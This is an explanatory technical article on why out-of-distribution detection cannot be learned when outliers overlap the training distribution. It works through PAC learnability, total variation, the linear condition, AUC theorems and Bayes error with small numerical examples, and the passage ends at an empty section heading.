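# Why out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned when outliers overlap the training distribution

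## What is an out-of-distribution detector asked to do, and how are its errors counted?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the probability distribution that supplied its training data or from some other distribution. When a detector flags an input, the system can decline to answer or hand the case to a person. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, cite the examples of a self-driving car in novel driving conditions and a medical-image classifier used on a different patient population. Closely related tasks include novelty detection, anomaly detection and open-set recognition. In practice, detectors do reasonably well on a number of benchmarks. However, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*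 that no algorithm can learn the task from ordinary data alone if it must cope with every possible source of outliers. Overlap between outliers and ordinary data is a main reason. The meaning of this result depends heavily on how error, learning and overlap are defined.

### A digit classifier that receives letters

A neural network trained on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, has ten outputs, one per digit. It assigns one of the ten digits to any image, even a handwritten H. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) provides a convenient test case, with handwritten letters taken from the same archive as MNIST's digits and converted to the same format of 28 by 28 pixels. A digit classifier can therefore process the letters without any changes, and neither image size nor file format distinguishes them from the digits.

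The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence. The network's last step, the softmax, turns the ten raw outputs into ten positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest is the confidence. The detector accepts an image as ordinary if the confidence is above a threshold and flags it otherwise. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that most other detectors also use some function to score each input and compare the score with a threshold.

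Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested digit classifiers on the EMNIST letters. A normally trained network had a mean confidence of 91.5% on the letters, although none of its answers could be right. Their training method, which used some 50 million natural images as outliers but no letters, reduced this to 27.1%, while confidence on digits stayed at 98.4%. They did not expect any method to separate the two perfectly, because even humans cannot tell some letters, such as i and l, from digits. Cohen and colleagues had earlier trained classifiers on digits and letters together, and found that the lowercase L, the lowercase I and the digit 1 were among the classes most often confused. They had converted the characters to a common size, which removed any help that relative size might have given.

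### Counting the errors

Write P for the training distribution, here that of digit images, and Q for the outlier distribution, here that of letters. At test time a fraction α of the inputs, the outlier share, comes from Q and the rest comes from P. A detector h can go wrong in two ways. Its false-alarm rate is the share of P that it rejects, and its miss rate is the share of Q that it accepts. The detection risk weights the two by how often each kind of input turns up:

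R_α(h) = (1 − α) · P(h rejects) + α · Q(h accepts)

This is the probability that the detector is wrong about a random test input. Fang and colleagues use a broader version, in which the system must also classify each ordinary input correctly. The formula above follows Garov and Chaudhuri, who leave out the classes.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports that, with the threshold set so that 95% of digits pass, between 22% and 28% of letters also pass, depending on the score. The worst score therefore has a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a miss rate of 0.28. If half of all inputs are letters, its risk is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.165. If only one input in a hundred is a letter, its risk falls to 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.28 ≈ 0.052. But a detector that accepts everything has a risk equal to the outlier share α, which is now 0.01, so its risk is about five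 times lower even though it catches no letters. The outlier share is therefore part of the problem, and the engineer usually does not know it in deployment.

Partly for this reason, researchers most often report a figure that involves neither a threshold nor an outlier share. Let r be a score that is higher for inputs that look more ordinary, and draw X from P and X′ from Q independently. Then

AUC = Pr(r(X) > r(X′)) + ½ · Pr(r(X) = r(X′))

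The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random ordinary input ranks above a random outlier, with ties counted as one half. A constant score gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. On the letters, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 88.0% for the normally trained network and 99.0% for their best one. The normally trained network reached 88.0% even though its mean confidence on letters was 91.5%, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A network can be very overconfident about letters and still be slightly more confident about digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, caution that the AUC is not ideal when one kind of input is far more common than the other. If outliers are rare enough, nearly all the alarms from a detector with a high AUC may be false.

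### What it means to learn the task

The theorems use "learn" in the sense of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). In the textbook version in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a learner receives independent, correctly labelled examples from an unknown distribution and returns one rule from a fixed set, called the hypothesis space. The tolerated error is ε, and δ is the allowed probability that an unrepresentative sample leads the learner to exceed it. The hypothesis space is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, there is a single sample size that suffices for every distribution.

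A short argument shows how such a guarantee is possible. Suppose there are finitely many rules, |H| in total, one of which is perfect, and the learner returns any rule that fits all the examples. A rule with error above ε fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). The probability that any such rule fits all m examples is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm), which falls to δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For 1,000 rules, an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, 991 examples are enough, whatever the distribution.

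Often no rule in the space is perfect, so the learner is judged by its excess risk, which is the risk of the rule it returns minus the lowest risk available in the space. For infinite spaces, the VC dimension replaces the count |H|. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension two, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. In ordinary supervised classification with two labels, a hypothesis space is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

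To carry this over to detection, call a pair (P, Q) together with an outlier share a domain, and call the set of domains on which the learner must succeed the domain space. Let h_S be the detector that the learner returns from a sample S of n points. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm and some sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero satisfy, for every domain in the space,

average over samples S of ( R_α(h_S) − inf R_α(h) ) ≤ ε(n)

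where the infimum runs over the hypothesis space. The bound ε(n) may not vary with the domain, so the most awkward domain sets the standard. Garov and Chaudhuri call this kind of guarantee uniform learnability (they phrase it with ε and δ) and set a weaker, non-uniform version beside it, in which the necessary sample size may depend on the domain. They call detection realizable if for each domain the lowest available risk is zero.

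### A sample from one side only

In supervised learning, the domain space can contain every distribution. Detection is harder because P generates every training example. Garov and Chaudhuri describe the task as broadly equivalent to PAC learning with one of the two labels filtered out of the training data.

The counting argument above worked because each new example had a chance of at least ε of exposing a bad rule. Samples from P can never expose the rule that accepts everything. Its miss rate is 100%, yet it agrees with every sample, however large, so it survives with probability 1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trains an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both ordinary inputs and outliers, as a proxy for the best that any detector could do with the same image features. A standard detector has no outliers to learn from.

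Learning can be possible even when the data are one-sided. In Valiant's original protocol, the random examples were all positive. A learner could sometimes also query an oracle about inputs it chose, but it did not need to for one of his three classes of logical formulas. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a geometric example in which P lies inside an unknown axis-aligned rectangle, Q lies entirely outside it, and the learner returns the smallest axis-aligned rectangle around its sample. The returned rectangle sits inside the true one, so its miss rate is zero no matter what Q is. The false alarm rate can be bounded using four strips, one along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, each with probability ε/4 under P. If the sample hits all four strips, the learner's rectangle leaves out at most ε of the probability, and 4 · ln(4/δ)/ε points are enough for this to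 happen with probability at least 1 − δ. With the same ε and δ as before, that is about 1,750 points.

Here, all of the learner's information about Q comes from the domain space, not from the data. If Q put some of its mass inside the rectangle, the miss rate would no longer be zero.

### Measuring the overlap

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. For discrete distributions it equals half the sum of the pointwise differences, and also one minus the mass that the two have in common:

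TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| = 1 − Σ min(P(x), Q(x))

In a toy version of digits and letters, there are only three shapes: a plain stroke, which may be a 1 or an l; a double loop, which is always an 8; and a fork, which is always a Y.

| Shape | P | Q | Difference | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Double loop | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
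| Fork | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The event "stroke or double loop" has probability 1 under P and 0.2 under Q. The difference of 0.8 is the largest for any event, and it equals half of 1.6. A detector that accepts exactly these two shapes raises no false alarms but misses 20% of the letters. If it also rejects strokes, it catches every letter but rejects 40% of the digits. The best possible ranking puts double loops first, then strokes, then forks, and has an AUC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.96.

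For any detector that accepts the set A, the false-alarm rate is 1 − P(A) and the miss rate is Q(A). Their sum is at least 1 − TV(P, Q), which is the probability mass that P and Q share. This bound holds even for a detector designed with full knowledge of P and Q, and the Bayes error comes from the same shared mass.

### Equal supports without overlap

The theorems require P and Q to overlap in the sense of sharing mass. Fang and colleagues define P and Q as overlapping if both have positive density, relative to a common reference measure, on a set of positive measure. This is equivalent to TV being below 1, because TV is one minus the integral of the smaller density.

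Much of the discussion is about overlapping supports instead, which is a weaker property. The support of a distribution is the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. Let P be uniform on the unit interval, let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be the rational numbers in that interval, and let Q give qₙ probability 1/2ⁿ. Every subinterval of positive length contains a rational, so P and Q both have the whole interval as their support. Yet the rule "reject the rationals" has a false-alarm rate of zero, because the rationals are countable and P gives them probability zero, and a miss rate of zero, because Q gives them probability one. TV is therefore 1 even though the supports coincide. A simpler example is P uniform from 0 to 1 and Q uniform from 1 to 2, where TV is also 1 but the supports share the single point 1.

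The converse does hold on the real line and in any space of images, where distributions with disjoint supports do not overlap in the density sense.

Garov and Chaudhuri's paper contains a small mistake of this kind. One proposition states that detection is not realizable in any hypothesis space once the domain space contains a domain with overlapping supports. The rationals are a counterexample to the literal statement, because a hypothesis space that includes the rule "reject the rationals" reaches zero risk. The proof integrates the smaller of the two weighted densities over the set where both are positive, and it is sound for overlap in the density sense, so only the proposition's wording needs to change.

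The two notions are equivalent for digital images. There are finitely many images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, and a point in a finite set belongs to the support exactly when it has positive probability. A single bitmap that a writer could produce both as a 1 and as an l is therefore enough for overlap in either sense, though its probability may be close to zero. Visual similarity doesn't determine the amount of overlap, because two strokes can look the same to a person and still differ in their pixels. Cohen and colleagues thought more sophisticated classifiers might tell apart the characters that theirs confused.

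## What do the impossibility theorems say, and how are they proved?

Under mild conditions, a single overlapping domain is enough to make detection unlearnable. Fang, Li and colleagues proved this for the detection risk in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and their longer 2024 version added theorems for the AUC. The broadest results concern the total space, the domain space that contains every possible domain. No learner succeeds there under either measure, unless its hypothesis space is so poor that there is nothing to choose. Another theorem, for neural networks, covers far smaller domain spaces. All the proofs rest on the fact that the sample is drawn from P alone, so its distribution doesn't depend on the outlier share or the outlier distribution.

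### The learner's risk is a straight line

A sample without outliers carries no information about α. Fang and colleagues build this into the domain space. Whenever the space contains a pair (P, Q) with one outlier share, it must contain the same pair with every other share from 0 up to, but not including, 1. They call such a space prior-unknown. (Garov and Chaudhuri's definitions let the learner know α.)

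Fix one pair (P, Q) and a sample size n. Let a be the false-alarm rate of the detector that the learner returns, averaged over samples, and let b be its average miss rate. Neither a nor b varies with α, because the sample doesn't. The learner's expected risk is therefore

(1 − α) · a + α · b

Plotted against α, this is a straight line from height a to height b. More data or a better algorithm can change a and b, but the graph between them will still be a straight line.

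Let B(α) be the lowest risk available in the hypothesis space when the outlier share is α. As α goes from 0 to 1, each detector's risk follows a straight line from its false-alarm rate to its miss rate, and B is the lower edge of all these lines. B is therefore concave, so it never falls below the straight segment between any two of its points but may rise above it.

In the toy version of digits and letters, the curve bulges. Any sensible detector accepts double loops and rejects forks, so the only choice left is whether to accept strokes. Strokes make up 40% of the digits and 20% of the letters, so accepting them gives a risk of 0.2α and rejecting them gives 0.4(1 − α).

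| Outlier share α | Accept strokes | Reject strokes | Lowest risk B(α) | Accept strokes with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.133 |
| 1/4 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.133 |
| 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| 2/3 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 9/10 | 0.180 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.133 |

As α goes from 0 to 1, the lowest possible risk rises from zero to 0.133 at α = 2/3, then falls back to zero. A learner that always accepts strokes achieves this minimum up to α = 2/3, but its risk keeps rising after that. A learner that accepts strokes two times in three has a constant risk of 0.133, which equals the minimum at α = 2/3 but exceeds it by 0.133 at both ends. No other line has a smaller worst-case gap from the minimum.

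If detection is learnable, the learner's line lies within ε(n) of B at every α, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as the sample grows. B is then a limit of straight lines and must itself be straight. This is what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition:

inf R_α(h) = (1 − α) · inf P(h rejects) + α · inf Q(h accepts)

The infima run over the hypothesis space, and the equation must hold for every α. The share α = 1 is not in the domain space, so the proof handles this endpoint by letting α approach 1.

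They got the idea for the condition from an experiment. They took a detector based on the energy score, which is a smoothed version of a network's largest output, and plotted its estimated risk against α for samples of 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000. All three plots were necessarily straight lines. The lowest available risk was also a straight line when there was no overlap, but overlap bent it, so the detector's lines could not match it.

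### One detector must be nearly best on both sides

The linear condition has an equivalent form that is often easier to check. For any tolerance, however small, a single detector must come within that tolerance of both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate in the hypothesis space.

Suppose B is straight. Then the lowest risk at α = 1/2 is the average of the two separate minima. If a detector's risk there is within ε of the lowest, its distances from the two minima average at most ε. Neither distance is negative, so neither exceeds 2ε, and the detector is nearly best on both sides. Conversely, if a detector is nearly best on both sides, its line runs just above the segment joining the ends of B. B lies on or above that segment because it is concave, and it cannot rise above the detector's line because it is the lowest risk. The gap between the segment and the line can be made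 arbitrarily small, so B must be straight.

If the domain space consists of one pair (P, Q) at every α, the linear condition is sufficient as well as necessary for learnability. Fang and colleagues prove sufficiency with an algorithm that does not use the data. Given n examples, it returns a detector chosen in advance, whose false-alarm rate and miss rate are each within 2/n of their minima. The detector can be chosen in advance because the learner is given the domain space. So when the linear condition fails for a pair, even a learner that is given P and Q exactly, and lacks only α, cannot succeed.

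When the same P can be paired with several outlier distributions, a single detector must be nearly optimal on P and on each of them. Fang and colleagues call this requirement compatibility and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for learnability when the inputs are bounded and the domain space contains only finitely many training distributions. If compatibility holds under these conditions, the excess risk can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

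Overlap alone does not violate the linear condition. Suppose the hypothesis space for the three shapes contains only two detectors, one that accepts strokes and double loops and one that accepts everything. Neither raises false alarms, but the first misses fewer letters because it rejects forks. No detector in the space does better than the first on either kind of error, so detection is learnable with this hypothesis space. The first detector still misses one letter in five, but learnability only requires the learner to match the best detector in its hypothesis space, which is easy when the space contains only poor detectors.

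### Overlap makes the lowest risk positive

The overlap lemma therefore needs an assumption about the hypothesis space. If a prior-unknown domain space contains at least one overlapping pair (P, Q), and the hypothesis space can bring the false-alarm rate on P and the miss rate on Q to zero, then the linear condition fails and detection is not learnable. The same detector need not achieve both rates. The assumption holds automatically if the hypothesis space contains the rule that accepts everything and the rule that rejects everything.

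Under this assumption B is zero at both ends, so the linear condition would force it to be zero everywhere, but the proof shows that it is positive in between. Let p and q be the densities of P and Q. For each positive integer m, let A_m be the set where both densities are at least 1/m. These sets grow with m and their union is the region of overlap, so μ(A_m) is positive for some m.

At each point of A_m a detector either accepts or rejects. Accepting adds at least α/m to the risk per unit of measure, because outliers occur there, and rejecting adds at least (1 − α)/m, because ordinary inputs occur there too. Every detector h therefore satisfies

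R_α(h) ≥ min(α, 1 − α) · μ(A_m) / m

The right-hand side is positive for every α strictly between 0 and 1 and does not depend on h, so the lowest risk is also positive and B is not straight. Fang and colleagues prove this for any number of ordinary classes and any loss that is zero only for correct answers. In the general case, only the factor min(α, 1 − α) changes.

### How large the unavoidable excess is

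The lemma shows that the excess risk cannot vanish, but not how large it must be. With 0–1 loss and one ordinary class, the total variation distance gives a lower bound. Any detector's two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV(P, Q), so their averages a and b do too, and the larger of a and b is at least (1 − TV(P, Q))/2.

Suppose the hypothesis space contains the two constant rules. If a is the larger, consider α = 0. Every input is then ordinary, the rule that accepts everything has zero risk, and the learner's excess risk is a. If b is the larger, let α approach 1. The risk of rejecting everything then approaches zero, and the learner's excess risk approaches b. In either case,

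sup over α of the expected excess risk ≥ (1 − TV(P, Q)) / 2

The bound is the same for any sample size. For the three shapes, TV is 0.8, so the bound is 0.1, slightly below the true minimum of 0.133 in the table. The bound is exact when some detector, possibly a randomized one, has two equal error rates whose sum is the smallest any detector can achieve.

The excess risk, as a function of the outlier share, is a straight line minus a concave curve, so it is convex and is largest at one end of the range. Near either end, almost all inputs are of one kind, so one of the constant rules is nearly perfect. The learner does worse because it must choose a detector without information about which end the share is near.

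How much this matters in practice depends on the overlap. If TV is 0.99, the bound is 0.005. Detection is still formally unlearnable because the excess risk never falls to zero, but this argument does not rule out a detector whose risk stays within half a percentage point of the best at every α. However, the argument applies to only one pair (P, Q), and a domain space with many outlier distributions for the same P can force a much larger excess risk.

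### All domains at once

The total-space theorem for risk follows from the overlap lemma. It covers every hypothesis space in which at least two detectors disagree about some input x. Suppose P and Q both put all their probability on x. Then P and Q overlap completely, the detector that accepts x has a false-alarm rate of zero, and the detector that rejects x has a miss rate of zero, so the lemma applies. Since the total space contains this domain at every outlier share, detection is not learnable.

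Every training sample in this domain consists of n copies of x. The lowest risk is the smaller of α and 1 − α, so it rises linearly until α reaches one half and then falls linearly. The total variation distance is zero, so the bound is one half, and a learner that classifies x by tossing a coin attains it.

The example proves the theorem even though nobody would expect a detector to work when an outlier is the same image as an ordinary input. A distribution-free guarantee must hold for every domain, so one counterexample refutes it, however contrived. The case is also nontrivial by the standards of learning theory. In supervised learning, an input with a random label does not prevent learning, because labelled examples reveal which label is more common and the learner's excess risk still tends to zero. Using such an extreme example also lets the theorem cover hypothesis spaces of any VC dimension,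 including those that do not contain the constant rules.

We learn little about typical detection tasks from this example. Excluding every domain in which P and Q are equal would remove it but would not restore learnability, because the overlap lemma also applies to less extreme pairs, such as the three shapes. With a rich hypothesis space, one would have to exclude every overlapping pair, and Fang and colleagues prove further impossibility theorems for disjoint supports. They interpret their results to mean that no single algorithm will work in all settings and that different settings need different algorithms. The theorem supports this interpretation, but not the stronger claim that detection must fail on any given pair of datasets.

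### The theorem for rankings

The AUC does not depend on the outlier share α, so not knowing α cannot make it unlearnable. For a single pair (P, Q), the best ranking sorts inputs by the ratio of p to q. A learner designed for that pair can return this ranking even if P and Q overlap. The AUC theorems therefore need at least two outlier distributions, Q and Q′, paired with the same P.

The straight line now comes from mixing outliers. Let a fraction λ of the outliers come from Q and the rest from Q′. The AUC of a fixed ranking is an average over outliers, so against the mixture it equals λ times its AUC against Q plus (1 − λ) times its AUC against Q′. The learner's sample is the same in all these cases, and its expected AUC is therefore straight in λ. If the learner comes close to the best AUC against both Q and Q′, it must come close to the weighted average of the two against the mixture.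 This gives a linear condition for the AUC:

sup AUC(r; P, λQ + (1 − λ)Q′) = λ · sup AUC(r; P, Q) + (1 − λ) · sup AUC(r; P, Q′)

In general the left-hand side can be smaller, because a single ranking has to serve against both kinds of outlier.

A small example has just two images, u and v. The training distribution P produces each half the time. The outliers are either always u or always v, and the learner cannot tell which.

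| Ranking | AUC if outliers are always u | AUC if outliers are always v | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| v above u | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| u and v tied | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| u above v | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The first entry comes from comparing a random ordinary input with the outlier u. Half the time the ordinary input is v, which ranks higher and counts as a full success. The other half of the time it is also u, so the two tie, which counts as half a success. The total is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and no ranking does better.

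The two AUCs in every row average 1/2. A learner's expected AUC therefore also averages 1/2 across the two cases, however it uses its sample and even if it chooses among the rankings at random. In at least one case, its expected AUC is at most 1/2, which is 1/4 below the best possible. A constant score guarantees 1/2, and no method guarantees more. The linear condition fails because an even mixture of the two kinds of outlier is identical to P, so the best AUC against the mixture is 1/2, but the condition requires 3/4.

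Fang and colleagues derive the total-space theorem for the AUC from this example. The theorem covers every set of ranking functions in which two functions rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, and those two inputs serve as u and v. The example is less degenerate than the one for risk, because a learner that knew which image the outliers were could do better than chance.

Their general lemma for the AUC describes when the same conflict arises. Let A be the region where P overlaps Q, and A′ the region where P overlaps Q′. Suppose that P gives some probability to the part of each region outside the other, and that the available rankings can reach the best possible AUC against Q and against Q′. Then detection is not learnable. Against Q, inputs found only in A′ are certain to be ordinary, so the best ranking puts them above inputs found only in A. Against Q′, the best ranking reverses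 that order. The lemma's conditions involve two overlapping domains, although Fang and colleagues write in their commentary as if one were sufficient. With only one, a learner that knows P and Q can choose the best ranking.

### Neural networks

For neural networks with one ordinary class, the overlap lemma's assumption about zero rates always holds. Fang and colleagues consider two designs. The first is a fully connected network with one output for "ordinary" and one for "outlier", where the larger output determines the label. The second applies a fixed threshold to the softmax confidence, a rescaled version of it, or the energy score.

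Both designs can produce the constant rules. If all the weights are zero, the outputs equal the last layer's biases for every input. In the two-output design, the network accepts everything if the bias on "ordinary" is larger and rejects everything if the bias on "outlier" is larger. With softmax confidence, equal biases spread the confidence evenly over the classes, which puts it below the threshold, so the network rejects everything. One very large bias raises the confidence above the threshold, so the network accepts everything.

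So with either design, one overlapping domain in a prior-unknown domain space makes detection unlearnable. The network's depth and width do not matter, and Fang and colleagues note that the activation function does not either. The domain space can be as small as a single pair (P, Q) with an unknown share of outliers.

This proof relies on constant rules, which no engineer would deploy as detectors. They are relevant because the definition of learnability compares the learner with the best detector at each α, and when nearly all inputs are of one kind, that detector may be almost constant. The theorem may not apply to a hypothesis space without constant rules, just as it did not apply to the space with only two detectors, but the learner is then held to a less demanding standard.

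The network theorem for the AUC is narrower. It requires a discrete P and two outlier distributions, each concentrated on a different single input that has positive probability under P. The network must also be able to rank any chosen input strictly below all others. Fang and colleagues show that networks of moderate width can do this on bounded inputs.

### More than one ordinary class

Fang and colleagues' risk also counts classification errors, so no classifier has zero risk on P if two ordinary classes overlap with each other. The overlap lemma then no longer applies. Fang and colleagues conjecture that with more than one class, detection is learnable in some special cases even when P and Q overlap, including for neural networks. They therefore suggest that users who cannot avoid this overlap should consider detection with several classes instead of one.

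A small calculation suggests that the answer depends on the loss for rejecting an ordinary image. Let P and Q both put all their probability on one image x, and let ordinary copies of x belong to class 1 or class 2 with equal probability. Under 0–1 loss, when x is ordinary, guessing a class has an expected loss of 1/2 and rejecting has a loss of 1. Guessing is therefore best for P, while rejecting is best for Q. At α = 1/3 the lowest risk is 2/3, but the linear condition requires 1/3, so detection is not learnable. Ambiguity between the classes does not help here because guessing still has a lower expected loss on ordinary images than rejecting.

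Now suppose that predicting a wrong class has a loss of 1 and rejecting an ordinary input has a loss of 0.3. Fang and colleagues' definition of a loss permits this, although some of their positive theorems require that the loss for a wrong class never exceed the loss for a rejection. Rejecting x is now the best choice for both P and Q, so a single detector is best for both. The linear condition therefore holds, and detection is learnable on this pair at every α, even though P and Q are identical. This confirms the conjecture as literally stated, but only in a case where the detector rejects everything. A less artificial example is a digit reader given a stroke that might be a 1, a 7 or an l. If a wrong digit is worse than no answer, the reader may do best to reject such strokes whether or not any letters will arrive.

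## Is the obstacle the Bayes error or the unknown share of outliers?

When P and Q overlap, some inputs could have come from either. Every detector makes mistakes on such inputs, even one built with full knowledge of P, Q and the outlier share α. The best way to classify them also depends on α, which the learner does not know. The overlap lemma, by which a single overlapping pair can make detection unlearnable, relies on α being unknown. If the learner knew α, the unavoidable mistakes would raise its risk but would not, by themselves, make detection unlearnable.

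### The lowest risk with full knowledge

Suppose an oracle knows the densities p and q and the share α. If it accepts a point x, it is wrong about the outliers there, which adds αq(x) to the risk per unit of measure. If it rejects x, it is wrong about the ordinary inputs there, which adds (1 − α)p(x). The oracle chooses the smaller amount at every point, so its risk is

Bayes error = ∫ min{ (1 − α) p(x), α q(x) } dμ(x)

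where μ is the common reference measure. At α = 1/2 this is half the mass that P and Q share, or (1 − TV)/2. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, extends the link with total variation to every α. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so the Bayes error also equals

1/2 − ½ · ∫ | (1 − α) p(x) − α q(x) | dμ(x)

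*Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2025) takes an interpretation of the shared mass from the theory of couplings. If we draw an ordinary input and an outlier together, linked so that they coincide as often as possible, they are the same input with probability 1 − TV. Whenever they coincide, a detector gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them. This also shows why its two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV.

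An oracle that knows P and Q may still be unable to calculate this floor. When the coordinates of an input are independent under both distributions, computing the shared mass exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates it to any chosen relative accuracy. They also show that for Bayesian networks in which each variable depends directly on at most two others, even deciding whether there is any shared mass is NP-complete.

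The formula changes if the system must also name the class of each ordinary input. The oracle then compares αq(x) with the weighted density of each class separately. Garov and Chaudhuri give an example with α = 0.4 in which two equally common classes and the outliers all have the same uniform distribution. A system that first detects and then classifies accepts everything, because ordinary inputs have a share of 0.6 and outliers only 0.4, and then has to guess the class. It is wrong about all the outliers and half of the ordinary inputs, so its risk is 0.7, while rejecting everything has a risk of 0.6. When the distributions overlap, the best detector followed by the best classifier may therefore not be the best system.

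### Two bell curves

Let each input be a single number, with P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(2, 1), the normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2. The ratio of p to q falls as the number grows, so the best detector accepts everything up to a threshold t. Setting (1 − α)p(t) equal to αq(t) gives

t = 1 + ½ · ln((1 − α)/α)

The false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the miss rate is Φ(t − 2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

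| Outlier share α | Best threshold | Bayes error | Risk with threshold 1 | Risk with threshold 2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.30 | 0.0095 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 0.070 | 0.159 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.279 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.070 | 0.159 | 0.487 |

When half the inputs are outliers, the best threshold lies midway between the means, and both error rates and the Bayes error are 0.159. When only one input in ten is an outlier, false alarms matter more and the best threshold rises to 2.10. At that threshold, the detector rejects 1.8% of ordinary inputs and misses 54% of outliers, and its risk is 0.070.

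A detector tuned for even odds, with its threshold left at 1, would still have a risk of 0.159. This is more than twice the minimum and worse than the risk of 0.1 from accepting every input. Of the 0.159, 0.070 is Bayes error, which no detector could avoid, and the other 0.089 is excess risk that comes entirely from assuming the wrong outlier share.

This comparison treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The general rule that Nielsen gives also assigns a weight to each kind of error, and only the product of weight and frequency matters. If a miss is weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the best threshold at α = 0.1 is 1 again. An engineer can choose the weights but not the outlier share.

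### Absolute and excess risk

Learnability concerns the excess risk, which is the learner's risk minus the lowest risk available in the hypothesis space. If the hypothesis space contains the oracle's rule, that lowest risk is the Bayes error. At α = 1/2, a learner that finds the threshold 1 has a risk of 0.159 and an excess risk of zero. It has learned the task perfectly in the sense of the theorems, even though it can never meet an engineering requirement of a risk below 10%.

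A positive Bayes error is not enough to make detection unlearnable. In an extreme case, P and Q are identical and the learner knows that the share of outliers, α, is 0.4. No detector can tell the two distributions apart, and the Bayes error is 0.4. Accepting every input achieves this error, so the learner can return that rule without looking at any data. A positive Bayes error is not necessary either, since Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility theorems for disjoint supports, where the Bayes error is zero.

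The Bayes error matters in the overlap lemma only because it depends on α, the share of outliers. It is zero when the inputs are all inliers or all outliers and positive when they are mixed, which violates the linear condition. The best threshold changes with α, and the learner cannot adjust its own to match because it does not know α.

The two kinds of risk are easy to confuse because (1 − TV)/2 is both the Bayes error at even odds and the lower bound on the worst excess risk when α is unknown. For the bell curves, this quantity is 0.159. At α = 1/2, the threshold 1 has a risk of 0.159, all of which is Bayes error. As α approaches zero, its risk is still 0.159, but the Bayes error vanishes and nearly all of the risk becomes excess risk.

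In their introduction, Garov and Chaudhuri cite Fang and colleagues for the claim that detection with no risk is impossible when the supports overlap. That claim is about the Bayes error, but Fang and colleagues' theorem is about excess risk. In their appendix, Garov and Chaudhuri more carefully attribute the theorem to the learner's ignorance of α.

### Three assumptions about the outlier share

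That appendix covers three cases: α is known to the learner, α is fixed but unknown, or α is arbitrary, so the detector must do well at every value from 0 to 1. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the three cases are equivalent for both uniform and non-uniform learnability if detection is realizable, meaning that zero risk is attainable on every domain.

The proof takes a learner that works for one known share α and asks it for more accuracy than the task requires. To keep the risk below ε at every share, one asks the learner for a detector with

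R_α(h) ≤ ε · min{α, 1 − α}

Neither term of the risk can be negative, so each error rate is then at most ε. Any weighted average of the two is also at most ε, so the detector works at every outlier share.

The published proof divides ε by min{α, 1 − α} where it should multiply. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, division gives a target of 0.1. The rule that accepts everything meets that target even though it misses every outlier. The correct target is 0.001, which allows a miss rate of at most 1%. The theorem holds with this correction.

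The argument fails when no detector can achieve zero risk. A small excess risk at one share of outliers, α, then no longer implies that both error rates are small, and the detectors that are nearly optimal at one α may all be poor at another. For the bell curves, the threshold 1 is optimal at α = 1/2 but worse than using no detector at α = 0.1. Garov and Chaudhuri write that the learner must "essentially guess" α.

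When outliers overlap the training distribution, fixing the share of outliers α does not make detection learnable if the learner doesn't know its value. The learner's sample does not depend on α, so its expected risk is a straight line in α. If this risk approached the minimum at every α, even at very different rates, the minimum would be a limit of straight lines and therefore straight, which the overlap lemma rules out. Whether the learner knows α therefore matters more than whether α is fixed.

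### An overlapping family that a learner can master

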